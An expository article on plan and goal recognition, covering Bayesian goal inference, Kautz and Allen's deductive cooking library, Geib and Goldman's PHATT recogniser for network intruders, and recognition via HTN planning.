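# Inferring an agent's goals from its plans when the plan library or planning domain is known

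## The problem and what the observer is given

Plan recognition means inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does. The agent may be a person, a robot or a program, and the observer is usually a program. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of the wider field, cites methods from as early as 1978, which researchers applied in dialogue systems that had to guess what a user wanted. Later uses include intrusion detection and software that suggests the next step to its user. Plan recognition infers the goal that an agent's moves lead up to, whereas many other techniques predict the agent's next move from its past moves. Before the agent acts, the observer already has a description of the plans the agent might follow or of the actions available to it.

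An observer looks into a kitchen and sees a cook, the agent, boil a large pot of water. Boiling the water is an *action*, a single step that changes the world. The cook's *goal* is the state or top-level task the cook is trying to achieve, such as a bowl of spaghetti or a row of sterilised jam jars. A *plan* is a set of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. Their order may be fixed or partly free; for example, the cook can grate the cheese before or after the water boils. A plan for spaghetti might have six steps: fill the pot, set it on the hob, light the hob, boil the water, add the spaghetti, and drain it when soft. *Observations* are the actions or states that the observer sees, in this case one of the six actions.

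### Writing down an action

A program can reason about the kitchen only if someone has described what each action needs and what it changes. The usual way is to list an action's *preconditions*, the facts that must hold before the agent can perform it, and its *effects*, the facts it makes true or false. Boiling the water might look like this:

```
boil(pot)
  preconditions:  the pot holds water; the pot is on the hob; the hob is lit
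  adds:           the water is boiling; the kitchen is steamy
  deletes:        the water is cold
```

Pereira (2020), in *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models*, gives the standard semantics. A state S is the set of facts that are true now, and any fact missing from the set counts as false. An action *a* is applicable in S if S contains all its preconditions, and performing it produces the new state

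S′ = (S \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*),

that is, the old state minus the deleted facts plus the added ones. A goal is itself a set of facts, and a plan achieves the goal if every fact in that set is true once the last action is done. Each action has a cost, often simply 1, and a plan is optimal if no other plan for the same goal costs less.

A *planning domain* is the whole collection of such descriptions. Given a domain, a starting state and a goal, a *planner* searches for a plan. Most researchers write their domains in STRIPS, a notation from 1971, or in its descendant PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language.

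### The plan, a library of plans, or only the actions

Observers start with very different amounts of information. In the most informative case, the observer can read the agent's plan directly, perhaps because the agent is a program that stores the plan in memory. The observer must still infer the goal, because a plan is only a list of actions, and under the definition above the same list is a plan for many goals.

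Apart from dirtying the pot, the six-step spaghetti plan makes three facts true that were not true at the start: the spaghetti is cooked, the kitchen is steamy and the packet is empty. Any non-empty selection of these facts could be the goal, so there are seven possible goals. An observer who assumes that the cook does not waste effort can rule out three of them. A cook who only wanted steam would have stopped after the fourth step, and one who only wanted an empty packet could have tipped the spaghetti into the bin. A cook who wanted both but not the meal would have stopped after the fifth step. The four remaining goals are cooked spaghetti on its own and cooked spaghetti with either or both of the other facts. Assuming efficiency cannot narrow these down, because cooking the spaghetti produces the steam and the empty packet without extra effort. These two facts would ordinarily be called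 *side effects*, outcomes that the plan brings about but that are not its purpose, but the list of actions does not mark them as such.

The same thing happens in tests, though to a milder degree. Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, ran an established recogniser on four standard domains, with about 14 possible goals per problem on average. Even when given every action of the plan, it returned an average of 1.2 goals instead of one. Some of the excess may come from the recogniser's rather coarse scoring, so the figure is weak evidence about the plans themselves.

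Often the observer cannot see the agent's plan but has a *plan library*, a hand-written collection of the plans an agent may follow and the goals they serve. *A New Model of Plan Recognition* (Goldman, Geib and Miller, 1999) sketches one for the crew of an imaginary space station. A crew member who wants more power can either generate more (open access panel 1, start generator B) or use less (open access panel 2, shut off two experiments). One method of raising the oxygen level is to open panel 1, start generator B and then start the oxygen generator. A crew member who opens panel 1 and starts generator B may therefore want more power or more oxygen, and the library alone gives no reason to prefer either explanation. The paper also describes an awkward case that many libraries leave out, in which an action serves no further goal. Checking the temperature is a step in the plan for warming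 the station, but operators with nothing else to do often glance at the readings anyway.

Plan libraries make recognition fast. They list each plan with its goal, so the observer doesn't have to work out what a plan is for; whoever wrote the library has already decided. But Pereira calls writing a library laborious, and Albrecht and Stone add that the library may be incomplete, so the agent may follow a plan that isn't in it.

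The alternative is to give the observer a planning domain and a list of *candidate goals*, and let it compute the plans for each goal itself. Gusmão and colleagues state this problem in its now usual form. The observer receives a domain, a starting state, a finite list of candidate goals that includes the true one, and a sequence of observed actions. The actions appear in the same order as in the agent's plan, but any of them may be missing. If the plan has *m* actions and the observer sees *k* of them, the observation percentage is 100·*k*/*m*, or about 17 for the visitor in the kitchen. The observer must rank the candidates or give each a probability.

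Freedman and Zilberstein point out in *A Unifying Perspective of Plan, Activity, and Intent Recognition* that this arrangement lets the list of goals change without anyone rewriting the domain. The observer also no longer needs the library's author to have foreseen the agent's route, which may be one of many. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) generated five different plans for building the same tower of lettered blocks, then randomly deleted half the actions from each. A leading recogniser identified the right tower for one of the five.

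*Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025) describes the library and planning approaches as the two prevalent ones. Although they have separate literatures, *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing* (2016) shows how to translate a library into a planning problem whose solutions are exactly the library's plans, so an ordinary planner can do the matching. The main difference is that a person writes out the plans beforehand in the library approach, while a program generates them on demand in the planning approach. In both, somebody has fixed the set of goals in advance. If the cook is boiling water to dye wool and that goal is not on the list, the observer will still divide its belief among spaghetti, jars and tea.

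### From prior to posterior

How should that belief be distributed? Most current methods that give probabilities use Bayes' rule. Before seeing anything, the observer assigns each goal G a *prior* probability P(G). For each goal it also needs a *likelihood* P(O | G), the probability of seeing the observations O if G were the goal. The *posterior*, the probability of the goal given what the observer has seen, is then

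P(G | O) = P(O | G) × P(G) / P(O),

where P(O) is the sum of the products P(O | G) × P(G) over all the candidates and serves only to make the posteriors add up to one. Here is the kitchen with made-up numbers, after the observer sees the cook fill a large pot:

| Candidate goal | Prior | Likelihood of filling a large pot | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
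| Spaghetti | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Sterilised jars | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Tea started as the most probable goal, but the large pot makes it less likely because hardly anyone makes tea in one. Boiling the water doesn't change the probabilities, since all three goals require it and make it equally likely. Then the cook reaches for the spaghetti. If the likelihood of this action is 0.5 for a spaghetti dinner and 0.01 for each of the other two goals, the posterior for spaghetti rises to 99 per cent.

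The priors can change which goal ranks first. With equal priors, the large pot would have put jars slightly ahead of spaghetti (0.51 against 0.46), because someone boiling jars is a little more certain to need one. *What's the Context?*, Masters and Vered's survey of the assumptions behind goal recognition, found that authors often assume equal priors "without loss of generality" and leave it unclear whether their method can handle unequal ones. The survey also notes that a method may update its priors after each observation or fix them at the start, and that this choice can alter the result. Likelihoods are harder to obtain, since nobody has a table of how often people boiling jars fill large pots. Much of the difference between recognition methods is in what they use instead.

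### Whether the agent knows, and when the answer is due

In 1981, Philip Cohen, Raymond Perrault and James Allen coined the term *keyhole recognition* for cases in which the observer watches an agent going about its normal business. They contrasted it with *intended recognition*, in which the agent cooperates and acts so that the observer will understand. They were interested in the second kind. Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982) argue in *Beyond question answering* that people who put a question to a computer expect it to respond to goals and plans they have not stated, so a helpful system should recognise the user's plan and plan a useful reply. Cohen and Perrault make the more general point in their plan-based theory of speech acts that people who are trying to communicate want others to recognise their plans and may take steps to make this easier.

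In a modern version of this idea, a robot chooses actions that make its goal easy to recognize. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, Persiani and Hellström (2026) consider all the plans that reach the robot's true goal, and the robot prefers the one that would bring an observer's posterior closest to certainty about that goal. A cook with the same aim would put the spaghetti on the counter before filling the pot, which takes no extra work. On their test domains, however, more legible plans were generally less efficient, and some domains allowed less legibility than others. The method also needs a model of how the observer interprets the robot, which may differ from the robot's own description of the task.

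An agent can also work against the observer. Masters and Vered call recognition *deceptive* when the agent hides its goal or feigns another, and Pereira uses the term *obstructed* for an agent that knows about the observer and deliberately gets in the way. According to Albrecht and Stone, the vast majority of methods assume keyhole recognition, in which the agent doesn't know or care about the observer. This assumption is convenient because such an agent has no reason to choose a plan for how it looks, but it also helps an agent that is trying to deceive.

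In *offline* recognition, the observer has all the observations before it begins. In *online* recognition, it updates its answer after each new observation while the agent is still acting. Anyone who wants to help or intervene needs online recognition. Plans for different goals often begin alike, however. In the kitchen, the plans for spaghetti and for jars share their first four actions. Freedman and Zilberstein describe *worst-case distinctiveness*, which is the length of the longest sequence of actions that could begin an optimal plan for either of two different goals. Until the shared actions are over, the observer should stay undecided. *WoRD* (2026), which deals with an agent moving across a plane towards one of several known points, makes this a formal requirement. An observer that settles on a single goal too early has misjudged the evidence, even if its guess turns out to be correct.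 For example, an observer that is certain of spaghetti when the water boils can be right only by luck, and counting correct guesses would not reveal the error.

### Plan, goal, intent

Several papers explicitly use "plan recognition" and "goal recognition" interchangeably, and one of the founding papers, Ramírez and Geffner's *Plan Recognition as Planning* (2009), is about recognising goals. Masters and Vered object to this usage. They write that identifying a plan arguably identifies its goal, but the reverse does not always hold, since knowing where someone is going need not reveal the route. Even the first claim is safe only where the plan comes with its goal attached, as it does in a library, because the same list of actions can serve different goals.

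"Intent" is less clearly defined. Freedman and Zilberstein try to distinguish the kinds of recognition by the question each answers. Plan recognition identifies what the agent is doing overall, activity recognition what it is doing at the moment, and intent recognition why it is doing this. They observe that in practice researchers have mostly taken the "why" to be a set of goal conditions, although an agent may have chosen its goal for any number of reasons. Definitions of goal recognition also blur goals and intent. Pereira defines it as "the problem of discerning the intentions of autonomous agents or humans", and Masters and Vered define it as the problem of determining an agent's intent, but the methods select from a list of goals.

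An *intention*, in the stricter sense common in philosophy, is a goal or course of action that the agent has chosen and is committed to. It differs from a *desire*, which is an outcome the agent favours whether or not it has committed to pursuing it, and from anything the agent merely foresees. The cook may want supper and a quiet evening, foresee a steamy kitchen, and be committed only to the supper. A recogniser that returns "spaghetti" has identified a state of the world, which may or may not be what the cook chose and is committed to. In *Why Interpreting Intent Is Key for Trustworthiness*, Gimenez-Abalos, Oliva-Felipe and colleagues (2024) argue that methods which start from known tasks or planning domains remain "at a different level of abstraction to intentions".

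## Kautz and Allen's cooking library: recognition by deduction

Early plan recognisers often worked by running rules backwards. Making spaghetti involves boiling water, so a cook who boils water may be making spaghetti. Such rules produce enormous numbers of possible plans, and programmers had to decide, without a theory to guide them, which rules to apply and when to stop. Kautz and Allen (1986), in *Generalized Plan Recognition*, used deduction instead. They worked out what an observer must assume to deduce something about the agent's plan from a plan library and some observed actions. Goldman and colleagues wrote in 1999 that the paper had framed the discussion ever since, and CLAIR Lab's *PAIR tutorial slides AAAI 2026* (2026) still reproduce its diagram of a cook's plans. Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, gives the full theory with proofs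 and algorithms. The dishes below come from that version and differ slightly from those in the 1986 paper.

### The cookbook

The library links actions by two relations. Making spaghetti *is a kind of* making noodles, and making noodles *is a step of* making a pasta dish. Kautz complains that work on planning often confuses the two. Under the first relation, an action inherits the steps of the more general action, so anything true of pasta dishes in general needs to be written down only once.

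The top level of the library contains the plans that are not steps of any other plan, which Kautz calls *End events*. The two End events are preparing a meal and washing dishes. A meal is either a pasta dish or a meat dish, and the library lists four particular dishes under these two types. Every pasta dish has three steps: making noodles, making sauce, and boiling the noodles.

| Dish | Is a kind of | Noodles | Sauce |
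|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti marinara | pasta dish | spaghetti | marinara |
| Spaghetti pesto | pasta dish | spaghetti | pesto |
| Fettuccine Alfredo | pasta dish | fettuccine | Alfredo |
| Chicken marinara | meat dish | none | marinara |

The entries also include constraints. The cook must boil the same noodles the cook made, and must make them before boiling them. The cook must also be in the kitchen and, because the pasta is handmade, be dexterous. An observer who knows that Joe is clumsy can therefore rule out every pasta dish before Joe starts cooking.

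### What the observer has to assume

The observer can't yet conclude anything from this. Kautz shows why with a smaller library whose four top-level plans are hiking, hunting, robbing a bank and cashing a cheque. Hunting consists of getting a gun and going to the woods, and robbing a bank consists of getting a gun and going to the bank. So someone who is hunting gets a gun, but the reverse doesn't follow. An observer who sees a man get a gun can't deduce that he is hunting, that he is either hunting or robbing a bank, or even that he has any larger plan.

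Adding a rule to the library that anybody who gets a gun and goes to a bank is robbing it would not fix this, because a hunter who stops to cash a cheque would count as a robber. The observer would also have to wait for every step before concluding anything, but much of the point of recognising a plan is to predict the remaining steps.

Kautz's solution is to assume that the library is complete. He spells this out as several separate assumptions, which a program can generate from the library before it sees a single action:

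- *Exhaustiveness*: the listed kinds are the only kinds. If the cook is making a sauce that is neither Alfredo nor pesto, it is marinara.
- *Disjointness*: two types of event never overlap unless the library lists something that belongs to both. A pasta dish is not a meat dish.
- *Component/use*: an action that is not itself a top-level plan must be a step of some larger plan, and the library lists every plan it could be a step of.

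The component/use assumption does most of the work, because it turns the arrows round. In the cooking library only pasta dishes involve boiling, so it becomes

∀x. Boil(x) → ∃y. PastaDish(y) ∧ x = step3(y),

that is, for every act of boiling *x* there is a pasta dish *y* of which *x* is the third step.

With these assumptions, the observer explains each observation separately. To explain several together, Kautz adds a preference for the fewest top-level plans. A set of top-level plans *covers* the observations if every observed action is one of those plans or part of one. A *minimum cover* is a cover with as few plans as possible. The observer concludes whatever holds in all the minimum covers. A similar idea in medical diagnosis is to look for the smallest set of diseases that accounts for the symptoms.

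*Circumscription* is John McCarthy's formal way of assuming that nothing happens beyond what the stated facts require. Kautz proves that the three assumptions in the list are equivalent to circumscribing the library in particular ways. The preference for fewer plans isn't, because circumscription ranks one collection of events above another only if the second contains the first. It therefore can't rank a single plan C above an unrelated pair A and B.

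### One step, then two

Suppose the observer knows that there is no cream in the house, which rules out Alfredo sauce, and then sees the cook making noodles of some sort. Only pasta dishes have noodle-making as a step, so the cook is making a pasta dish. The library lists three, and by exhaustiveness there are no others. Fettuccine Alfredo needs Alfredo sauce, so it is ruled out. This leaves a disjunction of spaghetti marinara or spaghetti pesto.

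The observer can't narrow this disjunction further with one observation, but can still draw conclusions from it. Both dishes use spaghetti, so the noodles must be spaghetti, although the observer saw only "noodles". Both also include boiling, so the observer can predict that the cook will soon boil the noodles.

Now the cook makes marinara sauce. Taken alone, this means the dish is spaghetti marinara or chicken marinara. The observer can't yet combine this disjunction with the one from the noodles, because the cook might be making spaghetti pesto for one guest and chicken marinara for another. But if there is only one top-level plan, the same dish must explain both the noodles and the sauce. The noodles make it a pasta dish, and no pasta dish is a meat dish, so it can't be chicken marinara and must be spaghetti marinara.

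Under Kautz's rule, the observer assumes the smallest number of plans consistent with the observations, trying none, then one, then two, and so on. If the cook makes both Alfredo sauce and marinara, no single dish in the library uses both, so the observer assumes two. One must be fettuccine Alfredo. The other is either spaghetti marinara or chicken marinara, and the observer can't tell which until the cook does something that fits only one of them. No general procedure can decide in every case whether a set of assumptions is consistent, so Kautz's program builds the competing explanations in parallel and discards one when it finds a contradiction.

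In another of Kautz's examples, the constraints let an observer separate two plans even though the user starts the second before finishing the first. A computer user can rename a file by copying it and deleting the original. To modify a file, the user makes a backup copy, edits the original and deletes the backup. The observer sees the user copy *foo* to *bar*, copy *jack* to *sprat*, and delete *foo*. Each plan contains only one copying step, so there must be at least two plans. Deleting *foo* can't belong to the plan for *jack*, because renaming *jack* would end with deleting *jack*, and modifying it would end with deleting *sprat*, so it must belong with the copying of *foo*. Modifying *foo* would end with deleting *bar*, so the user is renaming *foo*. The observer can't yet tell whether the user is renaming or modifying *jack*.

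This flexibility can require much more computation, because the number of ways to sort observations into separate plans can grow exponentially with the number of observations. Kautz suggests assuming, if possible, that each new action continues the plan the agent worked on most recently. He says every earlier recogniser relied on some version of this assumption.

### Plans as sentences

In 1990 Marc Vilain analysed Kautz and Allen's theory by comparing plan recognition with parsing, the task of working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. An observed action corresponds to a word, a recipe to a grammar rule and a top-level plan to a whole sentence. The rule

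pasta dish → noodles, sauce, boiling

has the same form as the rule that a sentence consists of a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. Goldman and colleagues stress that Vilain wasn't recommending a parser as a plan recogniser. He wanted to know how hard Kautz and Allen's problem is, and for the restricted cases that he could translate into grammar, the known results about the cost of parsing carry over.

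But the restrictions matter, because a grammar rule fixes the order of its parts, whereas the cook can make the sauce before the noodles, between making and boiling them, or after both. This one recipe therefore needs three rules. A recipe with *n* steps that the cook can take in any order needs *n*! rules, which is 120 for five steps. Goldman and colleagues raise this objection with their space station example, where a crew member who has opened a panel may shut off two experiments in either order.

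Interleaved plans are even harder to handle with a grammar. Ordinary grammar rules require the parts of a phrase to be next to each other, but when a cook makes two dishes at once, the steps are like two sentences with their words shuffled together. Two three-step plans can be interleaved in 20 ways even if each keeps its own order. The cook might also make one batch of tomato sauce for both dishes, whereas a word in an ordinary parse belongs to only one phrase. Kautz's logical version can express all of these cases because it treats order as one more constraint and allows plans to share steps.

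### The fewest plans may not be the likeliest

If the observer next sees the man with the gun go to the bank, a single plan, robbery, explains both observations, whereas hunting and cashing a cheque would be two plans. The observer therefore deduces from the assumptions that the man is robbing the bank. Kautz points out that an observer who already knows the man is not a robber will instead infer that he is going hunting and cashing a cheque.

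Some invented numbers show the problem with preferring the smallest cover. Suppose that on a given day one person in fifty goes hunting, one in twenty cashes a cheque and one in a million robs a bank. If hunting and cashing cheques are independent, 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 of the population does both, a thousand times as many people as rob banks. The theory also ignores likelihood when two covers are equally small. It gives an observer who sees only marinara sauce no reason to favour spaghetti over chicken, even if this cook makes spaghetti every week and chicken once a year. Kautz concedes that in some domains the theory is "simply too weak" for this reason, and expects that one could add probabilities to it.

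Charniak and Goldman based plan recognition on probability in *A Probabilistic Model of Plan Recognition* (1991) and a longer 1993 paper. Their program starts from general facts about the world, written in logic, and uses rules to build a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain statement and each arrow marks an influence of one statement on another. As Albrecht and Stone describe the 1993 version, the root node stands for a high-level plan and has a prior probability, and the nodes below it stand for its parts. When the observer sees one of those parts, standard algorithms update the probability of the root. If this cook makes spaghetti marinara on three nights in ten and chicken marinara on one, and always makes the sauce for both, then seeing the sauce gives spaghetti a probability of 0.75 and chicken 0.25.

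The preference for fewer plans then needs no separate rule. If every plan has a prior of 0.02, a single plan that covers two observations starts at 0.02, and a pair of unrelated plans starts at 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The single plan is initially fifty times as probable. When the priors are very unequal, as with robbery, the pair can be more probable. Robert Goldman and colleagues give this as the main reason to prefer Bayesian inference to minimum covers.

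Charniak and Goldman's method requires someone to supply the priors. They were working on programs that understand stories, and they intended the prior of a plan such as shopping at a supermarket to be its frequency among the explanations of a large collection of stories. Their method also couldn't use the absence of an action as evidence. If a cook made marinara an hour ago and still hasn't touched any noodles, a chicken dish looks more likely than it did. According to Goldman and colleagues, neither minimum covers nor Charniak and Goldman's networks allow this inference, because neither represents the observations as a process that unfolds in time. Later work on task hierarchies with probabilities does represent them that way.

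### The recipe that isn't in the book

Charniak and Goldman's reply does not remove the assumption that the library is complete. In Kautz's library, boiling proves that the cook is making a pasta dish, because nothing else on the list involves boiling. The system would therefore conclude that a cook boiling water for tea, or to sterilise jam jars, is making pasta. The deduction is valid, but it rests on the false premise that the library includes every reason to boil water. Adding probabilities would not help here, just as it did not help with the cook who was dyeing wool, because, as Kautz notes, a Bayesian analysis also assumes that its list of hypotheses is exhaustive.

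*Assimilation in Plan Recognition via Truth Maintenance with Reduced Redundancy* (1990), a thesis written while this approach was dominant, objects that systems which depend on a complete set of stored plans "simply fail" when they meet a new one. It proposes to supply new planning information on demand and work it into the candidate plans. When the cook does something that appears nowhere in the library, the observer has no explanation, so the gap is obvious. This is arguably better than what happens when a new plan consists entirely of familiar actions, as with the tea, because the observer then gets a wrong answer with no warning.

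Adding to the library helps only until the agent follows another plan that the library lacks, and it can undo earlier deductions. Kautz's example is meat ravioli, which is both a pasta dish and a meat dish. Once the library includes it, the observer can no longer assume that pasta dishes and meat dishes never overlap, which is the assumption that excluded chicken marinara above.

Kautz offers the method for stereotyped behaviour, where the library's author can list every way of reaching a goal in advance. If the observer could build new plans from the preconditions and effects of actions, the number of candidates would be infinite, and in 1991 he had no way of controlling the search. He also assumes that agents don't make mistakes or change their minds halfway through a plan, though people often do both. To partly address this, he adds a top-level plan called Error, which can have any single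 action as its only step, so that the observer can treat a stray action as a slip.

End events, at the top of the hierarchy, need no further explanation, but Kautz suspects that they may be hard to identify and that "stay alive" may be the only one. He also states that the framework does not represent goals or beliefs as attitudes of the agent. This supports, at least for this method, the complaint of Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues that such methods work at a different level from intentions. For example, "the cook is making spaghetti marinara" applies equally to a cook who wants to please a guest and to one who only wants to use up the tomatoes.

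## Geib and Goldman's network intruder: task hierarchies with probabilities

Kautz and Allen looked for the fewest plans that could account for what the observer saw. Goldman and colleagues instead modeled an agent as having a few steps open to it at any moment and taking one of them. An observer who tracks the open steps can learn from the ones the agent takes and from the ones it repeatedly passes over. Christopher Geib and Robert Goldman turned this idea into a program called PHATT, the Probabilistic Hostile Agent Task Tracker, which they describe in the journal article *A probabilistic plan recognition algorithm based on plan tree grammars* (2009).

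*Probabilistic Plan Recognition for Hostile Agents* (Geib and Goldman, 2001) uses a small *task hierarchy* to describe the options of an intruder on a computer network. A task hierarchy is a plan library that breaks each task into smaller tasks until only actions are left. To steal data, the intruder scans the system for weaknesses, breaks in, gains administrator privileges, copies the data out and cleans up the traces. To vandalise a website, the intruder scans, breaks in, defaces a page and cleans up. A third goal, gathering information, also begins with a scan. The order is partly free, because the intruder can clean up at any time after the break-in, even before stealing anything.

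### Choosing from the open steps

The agent in this model makes three kinds of choice. It first picks one or more goals. It then picks a method for each task that has more than one. Finally, it acts, at each step picking one action from the *pending set*, which contains every remaining action whose required earlier steps are finished. Just after a break-in, a thief's pending set contains gaining privileges and cleaning up. Copying the data enters the set only when the thief has gained the privileges.

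An *explanation* is a complete story of this kind. It consists of a set of goals, a method for each task, and a place in the resulting plans for every observed action. Geib, Maraist and Goldman (2008), in *A New Probabilistic Plan Recognition Algorithm Based on String Rewriting*, calculate its probability as a product of the choices:

P(E, O) = P(goals) × ∏ P(mⱼ) × ∏ 1/nₖ

Here E is the explanation, O is the observations, the mⱼ are the methods the agent chose, and nₖ is the number of steps open to the agent when it took the *k*-th observed action. Geib and colleagues get the first factor by multiplying the priors of the goals in the explanation. They assume that the agent is equally likely to choose any open step and any available method, so a task with two methods contributes a factor of ½. More detailed assumptions about how the agent decides could replace either assumption.

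To find the probability of one goal, the recogniser adds up the explanations that include it and divides by the total:

P(G | O) = Σ P(E, O) over explanations that include G / Σ P(E, O) over all explanations

This is still Bayes' rule. The likelihood that was so hard to come by in the kitchen now follows from the agent's choices.

### The step that doesn't come

Suppose that, before anything is observed, an intruder is equally likely to intend theft alone, vandalism alone or both. This example leaves out information gathering and assumes that one scan and one break-in can serve both goals, as Goldman and colleagues' model allows. The observer sees the intruder scan the system and break in. These actions fit all three explanations equally well, and two of the three include theft, so the probability of theft is 0.67.

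Then the intruder defaces the home page, which rules out theft alone, and after that cleans up.

| Observed action | Open steps if vandalism alone | Factor | Open steps if both goals | Factor | Probability of theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | scan | 1 | scan | 1 | 0.67 |
| Break in | break in | 1 | break in | 1 | 0.67 |
| Deface page | deface, clean up | 1/2 | deface, clean up, gain privileges | 1/3 | 0.40 |
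| Clean up | clean up | 1 | clean up, gain privileges | 1/2 | 0.25 |

Ruling out theft as the sole goal would have lowered the probability of theft only to 0.5. It fell further because the observer did not see the intruder gain privileges. An intruder who also wanted the data could have done so on either of the last two turns, but this one did something else both times. The clean-up is therefore evidence against theft, even though an intruder stealing data would also clean up.

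In Goldman and colleagues' space station example, actions unrelated to either goal have the same effect. After a crew member opens panel 1 and starts generator B, the goals of power and oxygen each have a probability of 0.64. The crew member then checks the temperature and turns up the thermostat instead of starting the oxygen generator. The probability of power rises to 0.83 and that of oxygen falls to 0.31.

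The weight of a missing step depends on the assumption that the agent is equally likely to take any of its open steps. An intruder who always finishes one job before starting the next, and who starts with the defacement, would take the same four actions whether or not they also planned a theft, so the probability of theft would stay at 0.5. Goldman and colleagues suggest an alternative assumption, that an action becomes more likely the longer it has been pending. A missing step would then count for even more.

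The model also counts actions rather than elapsed time. If the intruder stops for the night after the break-in, the missing steps provide no evidence about the intruder's goals, because the intruder has not chosen other actions over them. The agent in the 1999 model also never abandons a goal, since a pending action stays pending until the agent does it. Geib and Goldman (2003), in *Recognizing Plan/Goal Abandonment*, call this a significant problem for real systems and add a way to recognise that an agent has dropped a goal.

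### Several goals at once

Because an explanation can contain several goals, the recogniser can follow an agent who switches between them. Geib and colleagues give the example of a person who looks after a small child, does the laundry and cleans the kitchen at the same time. Suppose a crew member on the space station opens panel 1 and then checks the temperature. If nobody checks the temperature without a reason, the crew member must want to warm the station, so that goal has a probability of 1. Power and oxygen have a probability of 0.66 each. These figures add up to more than one because the crew member may have all three goals. The model also predicts the next action, giving a probability of 0.47 each to starting the generator and raising the thermostat.

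Each additional goal multiplies the explanation's probability by another prior, so when priors are low the recogniser favours explanations with few goals without needing Kautz's separate rule. Whoever writes the hierarchy can also mark an action as something the agent may do for its own sake, and give that a prior. If the crew often glance at the thermometer out of idleness, a temperature check is then only weak evidence that anyone wants more heat.

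An assistant that acts for the user must also avoid treating its own actions as evidence about the user. In one of Goldman and colleagues' examples, a user takes an action that begins two different plans, and each plan has a probability of 0.67. If the user then takes the second step of one plan, the other drops to 0.33, but if the assistant takes that step, both stay at 0.67. The assistant's action still changes the pending set, so the model now predicts that the user will take the third step.

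### An intruder who hides

The 1999 model assumed that the observer sees every action, but an intruder has good reason to hide. Geib and Goldman's 2001 version therefore lets the recogniser infer actions that the observer missed. A defaced page implies a scan and a break-in, because in the hierarchy both must come before the defacement. The recogniser can also infer an action from its effects. If the logs have disappeared, someone must have deleted them.

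In Geib and Goldman's main example, the observer sees a break-in and then finds that the logs are gone. The recogniser may assume up to three hidden actions. It needs two, a scan before the break-in and a clean-up after it. The third is optional, and the different ways of using it bring the total to nine possible sequences. Theft and vandalism are equally probable, and either one combined with information gathering is much less probable.

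Geib and Goldman add that some actions are harder to hide than others. An intruder can probably hide a scan of a machine's ports, but not a flood of traffic that stops the machine from working. The model could include a separate chance of detection for each action. Their program treats every report it receives as true, though they acknowledge that this is doubtful when the agent is an enemy.

### Why the explanations multiply

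Suppose the observer sees five scans in a row, and each belongs to just one plan. Each scan could be the start of a theft, an act of vandalism or an attempt to gather information. That gives 3⁵ = 243 ways to assign the scans to plans, and ten scans would give 59,049. PHATT makes a separate copy of the explanation for each place an observation could fit.

Fixed orders keep the number down by limiting where an action can go. If a plan's steps can come in any order, almost any action may continue a plan already under way or begin a new one, so the recogniser can rule out very little. Geib and colleagues measured the effect with artificial hierarchies of 100 goals, in which every task had two methods and every plan had nine actions. They compared PHATT with a successor called Yappr, which stores only the unfinished edge of each plan and so has less to copy. The average times were as follows.

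| Order of the steps within a method | PHATT | Yappr |
|---|---|---|
| One step must come first | 19 ms | 7 ms |
| Every step has a fixed place | 41 ms | 7 ms |
| One step must come last | 193 ms | 20 ms |
| Any order | did not finish | 15,728 ms |

PHATT did not finish the unordered plans even when Geib and colleagues gave it several minutes. Yappr finished them, but took nearly 16 seconds to recognise a plan of only nine actions. Less copying reduces the computation needed for each explanation, but not the number of explanations. In *Assessing the Complexity of Plan Recognition*, Geib treats this number as the basic measure of difficulty, since a recogniser must consider every explanation to give a complete answer.

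Mirsky, Galun and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Plan Recognition Algorithms through Standard Libraries*, found an extreme case in software that teaches statistics to schoolchildren. After four observations, PHATT had 6,000 explanations, while SBR, a recogniser that lists the possible plans in advance, had two. Some tasks in this hierarchy can contain themselves as steps, and PHATT can keep expanding them as it runs, whereas SBR can only recognise the plans it has already listed. SBR is faster partly because it does less; for instance, it can't follow a student who leaves one plan for another and later comes back.

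### Letting a planner search the hierarchy

*Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning* (Höller, Behnke and colleagues, 2018) avoids listing every explanation by using an ordinary hierarchical planner to search for a single good one. A hierarchical task network (HTN) model has tasks and methods, as PHATT's hierarchy does, but its actions also have preconditions and effects. A plan must therefore follow the methods and also be possible in the current state of the world, which the 1999 model did not represent. The planner starts with a top-level task and keeps replacing tasks with their steps until only actions remain.

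To make this planner recognise goals, Höller and colleagues change its model in two ways. They add a new top-level task that the planner can replace with any one of the candidate goals, so the planner has to start by choosing a goal. They then force the observations into the plan. If the observer saw a scan followed by a break-in, the changed model works like this:

1. A special copy of the scan uses up token 0, which is there at the start, and produces token 1.
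2. A special copy of the break-in uses up token 1 and produces token 2.
3. A dummy action at the very end of the plan requires token 2.

The planner can finish only with a plan that contains both observed actions in the order they were observed. Other actions can come after them, and also before or between them if the observer may have missed something. The goal the planner chose at the start is the inferred goal. Ramírez and Geffner had already turned recognition into planning with a flat planning domain, but they ran the planner separately for each goal, while this method needs only one run.

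Höller and colleagues tested the method on 100 plans from each of two domains, cutting each plan off at every possible step. *Monroe* models emergency services. It has ten kinds of goal, and nearly 2,000 goals once you count the people and places involved. *Kitchen*, which they wrote themselves, has more than 1,000 possible meals made up of starters, main courses and desserts. Given ten minutes per problem, the planner solved 84 per cent of the Monroe problems and 99 per cent of the Kitchen ones, in median times of 43 and 3.7 seconds. When they deleted a fifth of the observations, it solved 61 and 85 per cent, even with a longer time limit for Monroe. For one of the Kitchen meals, the cook could carry out the steps in more than 2 × 10³⁷ orders, too many for any program to list, but the planner only has to find one of them.

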